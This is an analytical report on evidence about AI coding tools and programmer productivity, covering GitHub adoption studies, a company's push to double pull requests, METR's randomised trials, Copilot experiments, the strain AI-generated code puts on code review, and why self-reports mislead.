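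Vendors publish their own hallucination rates. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the rate as 4.2%, and later the same day as 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model must come from very different tests, and both may be correct. A buyer who saw only the launch post would still be badly misled about how often the model guesses.

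### Who gains from a large number

Vendors have the most obvious motive to exaggerate the gains from AI, but others have one too. Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, which is worth more if the gains are large. A manager who has paid for a thousand licences would rather report that the purchase was worthwhile. Investors lose money if people stop believing in the technology, and some investors are also suppliers. Marcus points out that Nvidia, which makes the chips, has financed many of the companies that depend on it.

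Academic work is only a partial safeguard, because researchers often need data that only the vendor has. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) uses figures on how often programmers accepted Copilot's suggestions, and concludes that Copilot "greatly impacts developer productivity across a very broad range of use cases". Accepting a suggestion shows that it looked useful at that moment, but not how long the programmer then spent fixing it or whether they finished the work any sooner. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic has a similar weakness.

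Sceptics also have something to sell. Zitron (2026), in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, advertises a premium newsletter at $70 a year, and people who pay to read an AI hater probably don't want to hear that the tools have improved. His numbers need checking like anyone else's. Luu cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue left out the first ten days of February and counted the first ten days of March twice. Another reader noticed that it included 30 February. The popular claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail needs the same scrutiny.

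Sellers of AI tools have a motive to exaggerate, so it makes sense to look for evidence from people who don't. METR sells no coding tools, and its early-2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down even though they believed it had sped them up. It is therefore hard to accuse METR of bias towards AI when its later trial finds an 18% time saving for returning programmers. That estimate is uncertain and only about a third of the saving in the Copilot trial, but it comes from real work, and the selection effect in METR's later trial may have made it too low.

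## The case that gains are real but limited by the rest of the job

An 18% cut in the time coding tasks take, like the one METR measured, saves less than 18% of a programmer's week, because coding is only part of the job. People who take the middle position accept that AI makes experts much faster at some tasks. But a job is a chain of steps, and the slowest necessary one (the weak link) limits how much gets finished.

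### The arithmetic of a partial speedup

Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's job and AI makes it twice as fast. In a 40-hour week, 12 hours of coding shrink to six, so the same work takes 34 hours and the whole job goes about 18% faster (40 / 34 ≈ 1.18). Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other work would still take 28 hours, so faster coding alone could speed up the job by at most about 43%.

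By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. To make a whole job ten times faster, AI has to speed up at least 90% of it. At Anthropic, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Economists have a version of this idea about quality. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas traces it to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs ten steps and a worker gets each one right 95% of the time, about 60% of the products come out right. A tool that makes one step perfect raises this only to 63%.

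Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had available in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a huge calculation in an instant, but someone still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

### How much can extra code replace?

Amdahl's law assumes that the worker needs the same mix of tasks as before. In practice, extra code may make up for a little less of something else, such as planning. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which also appeared in Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. Let X be the output of the step that AI speeds up and H the human work that has to go with it, both equal to 1 before AI. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, finished output is:

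Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If AI doubles X and H stays at 1, then Y = (1/16 + 1/2)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21, so output rises by 21%. As X grows without limit, the first term shrinks to nothing and Y approaches (½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. Unlimited code therefore raises output by only about 26%. The equal weights are purely illustrative, and the elasticity matters a great deal:

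| Elasticity | Gain if X doubles | Gain if X grows tenfold | Gain if X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 155% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | no limit |

The elasticity has a fairly small effect on the overall gain when the speedup is modest, but almost entirely determines it when the speedup is very large. Two people can therefore agree about today's tools and still disagree greatly about what much better ones would do.

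These figures also hold the human work fixed, which is unrealistic, because a programmer who finishes coding early can spend the spare hours on the rest of the job. In Gans and Goldfarb's model in *O-Ring Automation*, a worker whose task is taken over by a machine has more time for the others and does them better. Kwa's equations also allow for this. If a programmer who used to split the day evenly between coding and other work now divides it to maximize output, doubling the speed of coding raises output by 35% instead of 21%. If coding is instant, the programmer can spend the whole day on the other work. That doubles the time spent on it and raises the ceiling on the output gain from 26% to 152%.

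The weak-link argument is much stronger for teams and firms than for someone who does every step alone. A programmer with a free afternoon can test the code but can't make a colleague review it sooner. A surgeon who saves an hour on paperwork can't spend it operating unless an operating theatre is free.

### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea in May 2026 with data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They identified AI users from Microsoft's records of Copilot use and from traces that other tools leave in public projects, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads. They measured how much each adopter's output changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to a matched programmer from a year earlier. They required the matched programmer to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding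 date, so that both were in a busy spell.

The study's main measure is the commit, a set of related code changes that a programmer saves together. Autocomplete raised weekly commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total rise to about 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to about 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only about 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions for users) by about 30%.

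The table splits these totals into the extra effect of each generation of tool. The "formula" row is a prediction, explained below.

| Rise in weekly output | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Formula for autocomplete | (starting point) | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
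| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | n/a |

(Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish one themselves.)

Interactive agents make programmers more than eight times as productive when productivity is measured only by lines of code, but 20% more productive when it is measured only by releases. Much of the public argument about AI coding is between people looking at different columns of this table.

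Demirer and colleagues calculated the formula row by treating software as a chain in which each step combines the previous step's output with new human effort. They chose the formula's two numbers to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous step's output. With these values, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, while autocomplete actually raised them by 9.1%. If the formula is right, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the benefit that writing code faster could bring. Interactive agents do better because they also help with the later steps.

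The elasticity of 0.25 is shaky, however. It depends mostly on the steep drop from lines of code to files, and some of that drop may only reflect people accepting wordier code from a machine. If one ignores lines and starts from files, an elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling, fits the rest of the autocomplete row about as well. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and their production function highly stylised. The fall from commits to releases is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the formula or on how wordy the code is.

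Nobody assigned the tools at random, so some of the rise in commits may come from people adopting AI just as their work picks up. Demirer and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Even if all 23% were bias, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain. The timing also suggests that the tools caused much of the rise. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect shrank and levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November, about when Karpathy thought coding agents began to work.

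The evidence on releases is weaker than the evidence on commits. To calculate a percentage rise, the researchers needed people who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. This excluded most programmers, including everyone whom AI helped to make a first release. The 2,800 Claude Code adopters who qualified, out of about 17,000, made 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and for Codex were close to zero but very uncertain. The effect on releases also grew gradually, so 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it.

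### More apps, but no more use

Because a release has little value if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

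Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the stores. The researchers added up the downloads (or, for iPhone apps, the ratings) that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The total stayed about flat for iPhone and Android apps, and for Chrome it kept falling, as it had been before. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

This could mean that the extra apps are bad, or that people have limited time for apps and rarely come across new ones, so even good apps would struggle to find users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, and they warn that app use may take longer to respond.

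App store figures are weak evidence either way on whether AI helps experts. Nobody knows how many of the extra apps come from professionals and how many from people who could never have built an app before. If they are mostly from beginners, the unused apps are very weak evidence of how much skilled programmers gained. The figures also leave out improvements to existing apps, where many professionals spend most of their time, and software that companies write for their own use.

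### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of private work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. It later gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

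The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

He and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how much of this came from AI. When developers started using AI, their monthly pull requests rose by about 12% compared with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. The gain grew as people used the tools more, reaching about 46% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 among AI users and non-users alike, so this method can't identify the cause. It may have come from AI that affected everyone, such as automated reviewers, or from something else. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09.

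The true gain could be below the lower figure. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but the tools may not have caused all of that difference, because a developer having a productive year will also use them more.

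There is little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, as people can do when managers announce that they will count them. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, though this is not entirely reassuring, since AI also writes longer code. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests in general. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure whether customers wanted the new features.

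Engineers at every level of seniority had similar gains. Adoption raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the staff engineers above them, and these differences could be chance. Managers gained 86%, probably because many of them had been writing very little code. The age of the code mattered more than seniority. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be chance. This fits the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial, where the developers worked on mature projects they knew well.

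Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Still, $856 a month is small next to a software engineer's salary.

He and colleagues describe the company as close to a best case, with unlimited tools, many new projects and strong pressure from senior management. A firm with a small budget and twenty-year-old software should expect smaller gains.

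### Who reads the code?

At the company He and colleagues studied, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

By the weak-link argument, this should have limited the company's output. The company avoided this limit partly by having people do more reviews, but mostly by giving reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

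So far, the share of changes that developers later had to undo has stayed flat or fallen slightly. That may mean much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, but undone changes are a crude measure of quality. Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone undoes it, and people are now reviewing a smaller share of the changes. The measure also misses outages, like the two that Newport's engineer caused, and code that will be hard to change in two years.

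Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among those who had reviewed code before AI began writing it, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

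These are impressions, and only about 9% of the people invited took part, so frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to answer. Seventy-one percent of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether the design makes sense and what the change is for. A beginner would find those questions hard to answer, so the bottleneck may make experienced people more valuable even as it slows them down.

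Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code takes more work to review. A study by He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but went through no more rounds of revision than the same author's other work of similar size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. It also cites research finding that many AI-generated pull requests got no review at all. If people skip the easy ones, those they do review will be harder to review than AI-generated pull requests are on average.

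AI companies face the problem in an extreme form. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people left fewer review comments per line. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They worry mainly about safety, but a team that doesn't understand its own software will probably also be slow to repair it.

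### Weak links that AI may remove

The most important objection to the weak-link argument is that AI can work on the weak links too. If human review slows software development, AI can do the reviewing, which raises the limit on productivity gains. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this case against Jones's forecasts of fairly slow growth, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones agrees that growth could accelerate if machines took over the vast majority of the weak links, but expects that to take a long time.

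AI already does some code review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change to its code. More than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an AI agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. Newman and colleagues describe a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. By contrast, the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require a human to review every change.

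Using AI to review code has not yet solved the problem of keeping up with reviews for most reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most people said it made their reviews faster and better. Yet those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't, and if anything slightly more. This doesn't show that AI is useless for reviewing, because the people with the most to review are probably the most likely to use it. But the extra pull requests seem to take up whatever time it saves.

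The figures from Demirer and colleagues show that the newer interactive agents got a much larger share of the extra code as far as a pull request than autocomplete did, but not as far as a release. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36% and pull requests by 11%, less than a third as much. With interactive agents, commits rose by 109% and pull requests by 65%, about 60% as much. Releases rose by 28% as much as commits with autocomplete, and by only 19% as much with interactive agents.

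Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to narrow this gap as it takes over more of the later steps. But the adopters they studied all started by December 2025, so the study can't show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 have begun to narrow it. Some of the remaining steps will also be harder to hand over to AI than code review. In June 2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to choose which problems are worth solving, and faster programming does little to shorten the months that customers may take to try a new product.

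## What controlled trials with experienced programmers found

The studies that found large gains in output on GitHub and at the software company that set out to double its pull requests compared people who took up AI with people who didn't, and those groups may differ in ways that no adjustment can remove. Randomised trials avoid this problem. The most informative ones with experienced programmers are two by METR and a much larger set of experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. At face value, their results conflict even on whether AI helps.

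### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

The programmers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, breaking up anything that would take more than two hours. Coin flips decided which tasks they could use AI for, and they completed 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, a chat window and an interactive agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They used the agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. Nearly all had used chatbots before, but only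 44% had used Cursor, so the researchers trained every programmer in a live call.

The main estimate comes from this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The effect of allowing AI is e^β − 1. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but by chance those tasks had longer forecasts, averaging 116 minutes against 106 for the others. After adjusting for the forecasts, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Three-quarters of the programmers were slower with AI.

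The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. Researchers call this difference between the perceived and measured effects of AI on speed the perception gap. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%, although the researchers paid them more for accurate forecasts.

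The programmers could tell which tasks suited AI better, but they were wrong about whether it would help on average. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down.

### What slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The trial was too small to compare many groups of tasks reliably, so they treat these findings as suggestive.

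The researchers rejected several explanations that would have made the slowdown an accident of the experiment. Programmers reported their own times, but on the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. An unfamiliar editor is unlikely to be the cause, because programmers who used similar editors with and without AI were also 24% slower with it. The result also didn't depend on programmers dropping hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, since those who finished every task they had committed to were still 21% slower. Cheating was rare, with three cases of AI use in 54 recordings of tasks where it was banned.

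The explanations with some support mostly concern how well the programmers knew their projects. AI slowed them more on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks they could do from memory. It seemed to help when they lacked the relevant knowledge. One programmer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as when someone commits code) thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

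The experts also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One gave the example of a line of code that has to stay because of "this weird case of backwards compatibility", but the model had no access to that information. In very large projects, the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code, and someone then had to find and undo those edits.

Unreliable output was another likely cause. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and doing the job by hand.

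Nobody had to use AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. People kept using it partly because they believed it was saving them time, which is why the researchers count overoptimism as a cause of the slowdown as well as a surprising result.

To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and kept 74 recordings that met their quality checks. When AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of it checking and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100, that is roughly 11 minutes of checking and five of waiting. They also spent more time writing prompts and sitting idle. Together, these activities added more time than AI saved on typing and searching.

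The trial provides little evidence on whether more practice would have helped. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The only programmer then known to have more experience was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to suggest that skill matters. After publication, a second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that they had also used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. With both included, the estimated effect for experienced users is about zero, based on only two people.

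Some programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of participants kept using Cursor after the trial. The tool made them slower, but it may still have been worth having if they preferred easier work to faster work.

Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4. The trial is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 slowed experts on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they do not claim that AI slows most programmers.

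### The follow-up that broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as programmers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten programmers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. The group had a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

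With AI, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks (from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither interval includes the original 19% slowdown. But the first trial's interval began at a 2% slowdown, so a constant slowdown of 5%, for example, would be compatible with all three results, and the estimates alone don't prove that AI had begun to help.

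Some people reported the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from April, is right to object, because METR itself calls the data unreliable.

The main problem is who took part. More programmers than before said they would not do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. One of the new participants said that doing too much work the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" when you're used to taking an Uber. If the people who expect the most from AI stay out of a trial, the trial probably misses some of those who gain the most.

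The programmers who did take part also chose which tasks to submit, and randomly assigning those tasks to be done with or without AI can't correct for that choice. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR that they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, so it saves 2.5 hours out of ten overall, or 25%. If the programmer submits only the first seven to a trial, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%.

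Some bias also arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. Several programmers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which makes the refusals harder to interpret. Someone willing to work without AI for $150 an hour might refuse to do it for $50, even if AI had not improved. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and the withheld tasks, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

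The refusals show that many programmers strongly prefer working with AI, but they are much weaker evidence that it saves time. In the first trial, participants believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and most kept using it afterward.

Agents also made time harder to measure. If a programmer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and checks the result for 10, the task took either 20 minutes or an hour, depending on whether the wait counts. Some participants found it hard to say which. Others said that the quality of the work differed, or that they now chose different kinds of tasks because of what agents are good at, so the time saved may not match the gain in value.

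METR thinks that the selection effects probably make AI look less useful than it was, and that AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### An attempt to adjust for the missing tasks

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to estimate how much the selection might matter. Over the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where the programmer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The programmer who seemed to gain most saved 25%.

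TFD then assumed that the trial was missing half the tasks and half the programmers, and that the missing ones resembled those in the trial that gained most. For the missing tasks, adding the seven-point difference between 12% and 5% to the overall saving of 6% gives 13%, and averaging 6% and 13% gives about 10%. For the programmer who gained most, the same calculation averages 25% and 32%, which gives about 28%. The average of 10% and 28% is a little under 20%, and TFD reports an adjusted saving of 20%.

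TFD says this can't truly correct for the selection and is not a best guess. Some choices, such as the one-hour threshold and the use of the single highest programmer, deliberately favour a large saving. Assuming that half of everything is missing is also generous, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld at least some tasks, and they may not have withheld many. But the data put no upper limit on how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks. The programmer who avoided submitting 20-hour jobs that AI could do in two hours would have saved 90% of the time on them.

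So 20% is neither an upper limit nor a good central estimate. But the exercise does show that when the measured gain is small, the true gain could be much larger without being tenfold.

### Larger trials of an older tool

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), since published in Management Science, combines three experiments that companies ran in 2022 and 2023 while deciding whether to adopt GitHub Copilot. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool, older technology than METR tested. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose who got access first and who had to wait for months. The third company, an anonymous electronics manufacturer, gave everyone access within about six weeks, in random order.

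| Company | Programmers | Rise in weekly pull requests among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | 19 points |
| Anonymous company | 3,030 | 54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26% | 10 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined result, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 6% to 46%. This is surprisingly imprecise for a sample of nearly 5,000 people, because programmers' output varies a lot from week to week and many of those who could have used Copilot didn't. Two weeks into the Microsoft experiment, only 8.5% of the people with access had signed up. Two reminder emails from the company the following February raised the share to 42.5%.

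To estimate the effect on people who used Copilot, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in the share of people who used it. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the group with access completed 3.9% more pull requests, and its usage rate was on average only about 18 percentage points higher, so the estimated effect on users is about 22%. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise, and the standard error of that estimate is 22 percentage points. The main results in the table are more precise because they give more weight to the weeks when the difference in use was large.

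The 26% gain applies only to people who use the tool, so a manager who simply offers it should expect a much smaller gain at first.

Accenture had begun another experiment but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. In the surviving data, Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues leave this experiment out of the main result because there were no records of who had used the tool. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

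The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of pull requests after programmers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, attempts to compile the code (turn it into a program that runs) failed more often, possibly because programmers accepted suggestions before checking whether they worked.

Other randomised trials with professional programmers are scarce. *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören* (Thomas, 2026), a German blog post by the leader of a software team, lists four but omits the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues. Two of the four entries are METR's first trial and the experiments that Cui and colleagues studied. In the third, Google gave 96 of its own programmers the same task in summer 2024. Those with AI took 96 minutes and those without took 114, though the researchers warned that their confidence interval was large. The fourth followed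 106 programmers at a big software company for three weeks and found no change in the number of pull requests or the time they took, although 84% reported positive changes in their daily work.

### Why the results differ

| | METR, early 2025 | METR, late 2025 | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Mostly Cursor: autocomplete, chat and an interactive agent | Newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex | Copilot autocomplete |
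| Setting | Large projects that people knew well | Also smaller and newer projects | Ordinary work at three companies |
| Chance assigned | Each task | Each task | Each person or team |
| Outcome | Time per task | Time per task | Pull requests per week |
| Result with AI | 19% more time | 18% less (returning) or 4% less (new) | 26% more |

If people spend the same hours on pull requests, finishing 26% more of them means each takes about 21% less time. The gap between the first and last columns is therefore about 40 percentage points, and oddly, the older tool did better.

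One reason may be that a bad autocomplete suggestion wastes little time, since the programmer can glance at a few grey lines and keep typing. An agent that goes wrong can waste an hour, and in early 2025 agents often went wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because METR's programmers also used autocomplete on most of their tasks with AI.

Familiarity with the code probably matters more. The programmers in METR's first trial had spent years on one project and had little to learn from a tool. Microsoft's and Accenture's programmers were a broader mix that included recent hires and junior staff. METR's follow-up also included newer projects, but its new recruits seemed to gain less than the returning experts, the opposite of what familiarity alone would predict. The confidence intervals were wide and programmers chose which tasks to submit, so this difference may not be real.

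The choice of outcome matters too. METR's programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, whereas a count of pull requests can rise even if no task gets faster. Suppose a programmer completes 12 pull requests in a 40-hour week: ten small fixes of two hours each and two hard jobs of ten hours each. If AI makes small fixes more pleasant, and the programmer replaces one hard job with five more of them, the count rises by a third, to 16, although each task takes as long as before. Cui and colleagues think that the size of a typical pull request stays fairly stable within a company, which would limit this problem but not rule it out.

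Assigning AI by task also misses some benefits that assigning it by person captures. If AI helps someone understand part of a project on Monday, a task they do without AI on Tuesday may go faster too, which makes working by hand look faster than it is. Someone who has AI all the time can also reorganise their whole week around it, for example by running several agents at once. The 26% would include these benefits, although autocomplete offered far fewer of them than agents do.

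All of these results can therefore be true, and some of the disagreement may be chance. METR's first interval and the one from Cui and colleagues lie on opposite sides of zero, but METR's comes close to it and the other fairly close. The trials are consistent with autocomplete giving ordinary programmers a modest gain, the first agents slowing experts down on code they knew well, and the agents of late 2025 no longer slowing them down and possibly starting to save them time.

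### Are there any trials of 2026 tools?

There seems to be no published randomised trial of 2026 coding agents with professional programmers. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a paper from May, every earlier study of AI's effect on coding and other office work tested only autocomplete or chat. (This is slightly unfair to METR, whose participants were using Cursor's agent in early 2025.)

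Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (January 2026) tests the idea that AI helps most with unfamiliar code. In the trial, 52 programmers had to use a code library that was new to them. Those with AI finished only marginally faster, PPC Land reports, and scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, against 67% for those without it. The result is disappointing because METR's explanation would predict a clear gain in this setting, but the trial was a single exercise and the tool predates the 2026 models.

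The closest thing to a trial of a 2026 agent with experienced programmers was a study of social scientists. In March 2026 Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave a random 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months the researchers given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

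Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so papers may still follow. The trial also understates the tool's effect on people who use it, because many people with free access used it little and the control group could use AI too. For data analysis, 42% of those with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. Anthropic also recruited only people who had not yet started using agents, which excluded enthusiasts, as METR's follow-up did unintentionally.

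The study also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than those who hadn't, but researchers randomly assigned to receive the tool did not produce more papers. The early adopters may therefore have produced more partly because of the kind of researchers they were.

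## Why personal experience and surveys are unreliable evidence

Since there seem to be no published trials of 2026 coding agents with professional programmers, most claims about the newest tools rest on what their users report. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 95% of the software engineers surveyed said AI had made them more productive. But the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial also thought AI had sped them up, even though it had slowed them down.

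There are at least seven ways people can misjudge how much AI affects their productivity, even when their work hasn't changed. Most of these errors make AI look better than it is, but a few make it look worse.

### What people don't notice while they work

Someone who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it. People estimate long tasks badly. When Anthropic examined 1,000 real software tasks, the programmers' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.50 with the time the tasks took (1 would mean they had ranked every task correctly). Random errors would roughly cancel out over many tasks, but a person who expects AI to help will probably guess too high. If a programmer fixes a bug in 40 minutes with AI and says it would have taken two hours without it, nobody can check. Sometimes there is no time to compare with, because the person couldn't have done the task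 without AI. Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) reports a survey in which 64% of workers had used AI for work they couldn't have done alone.

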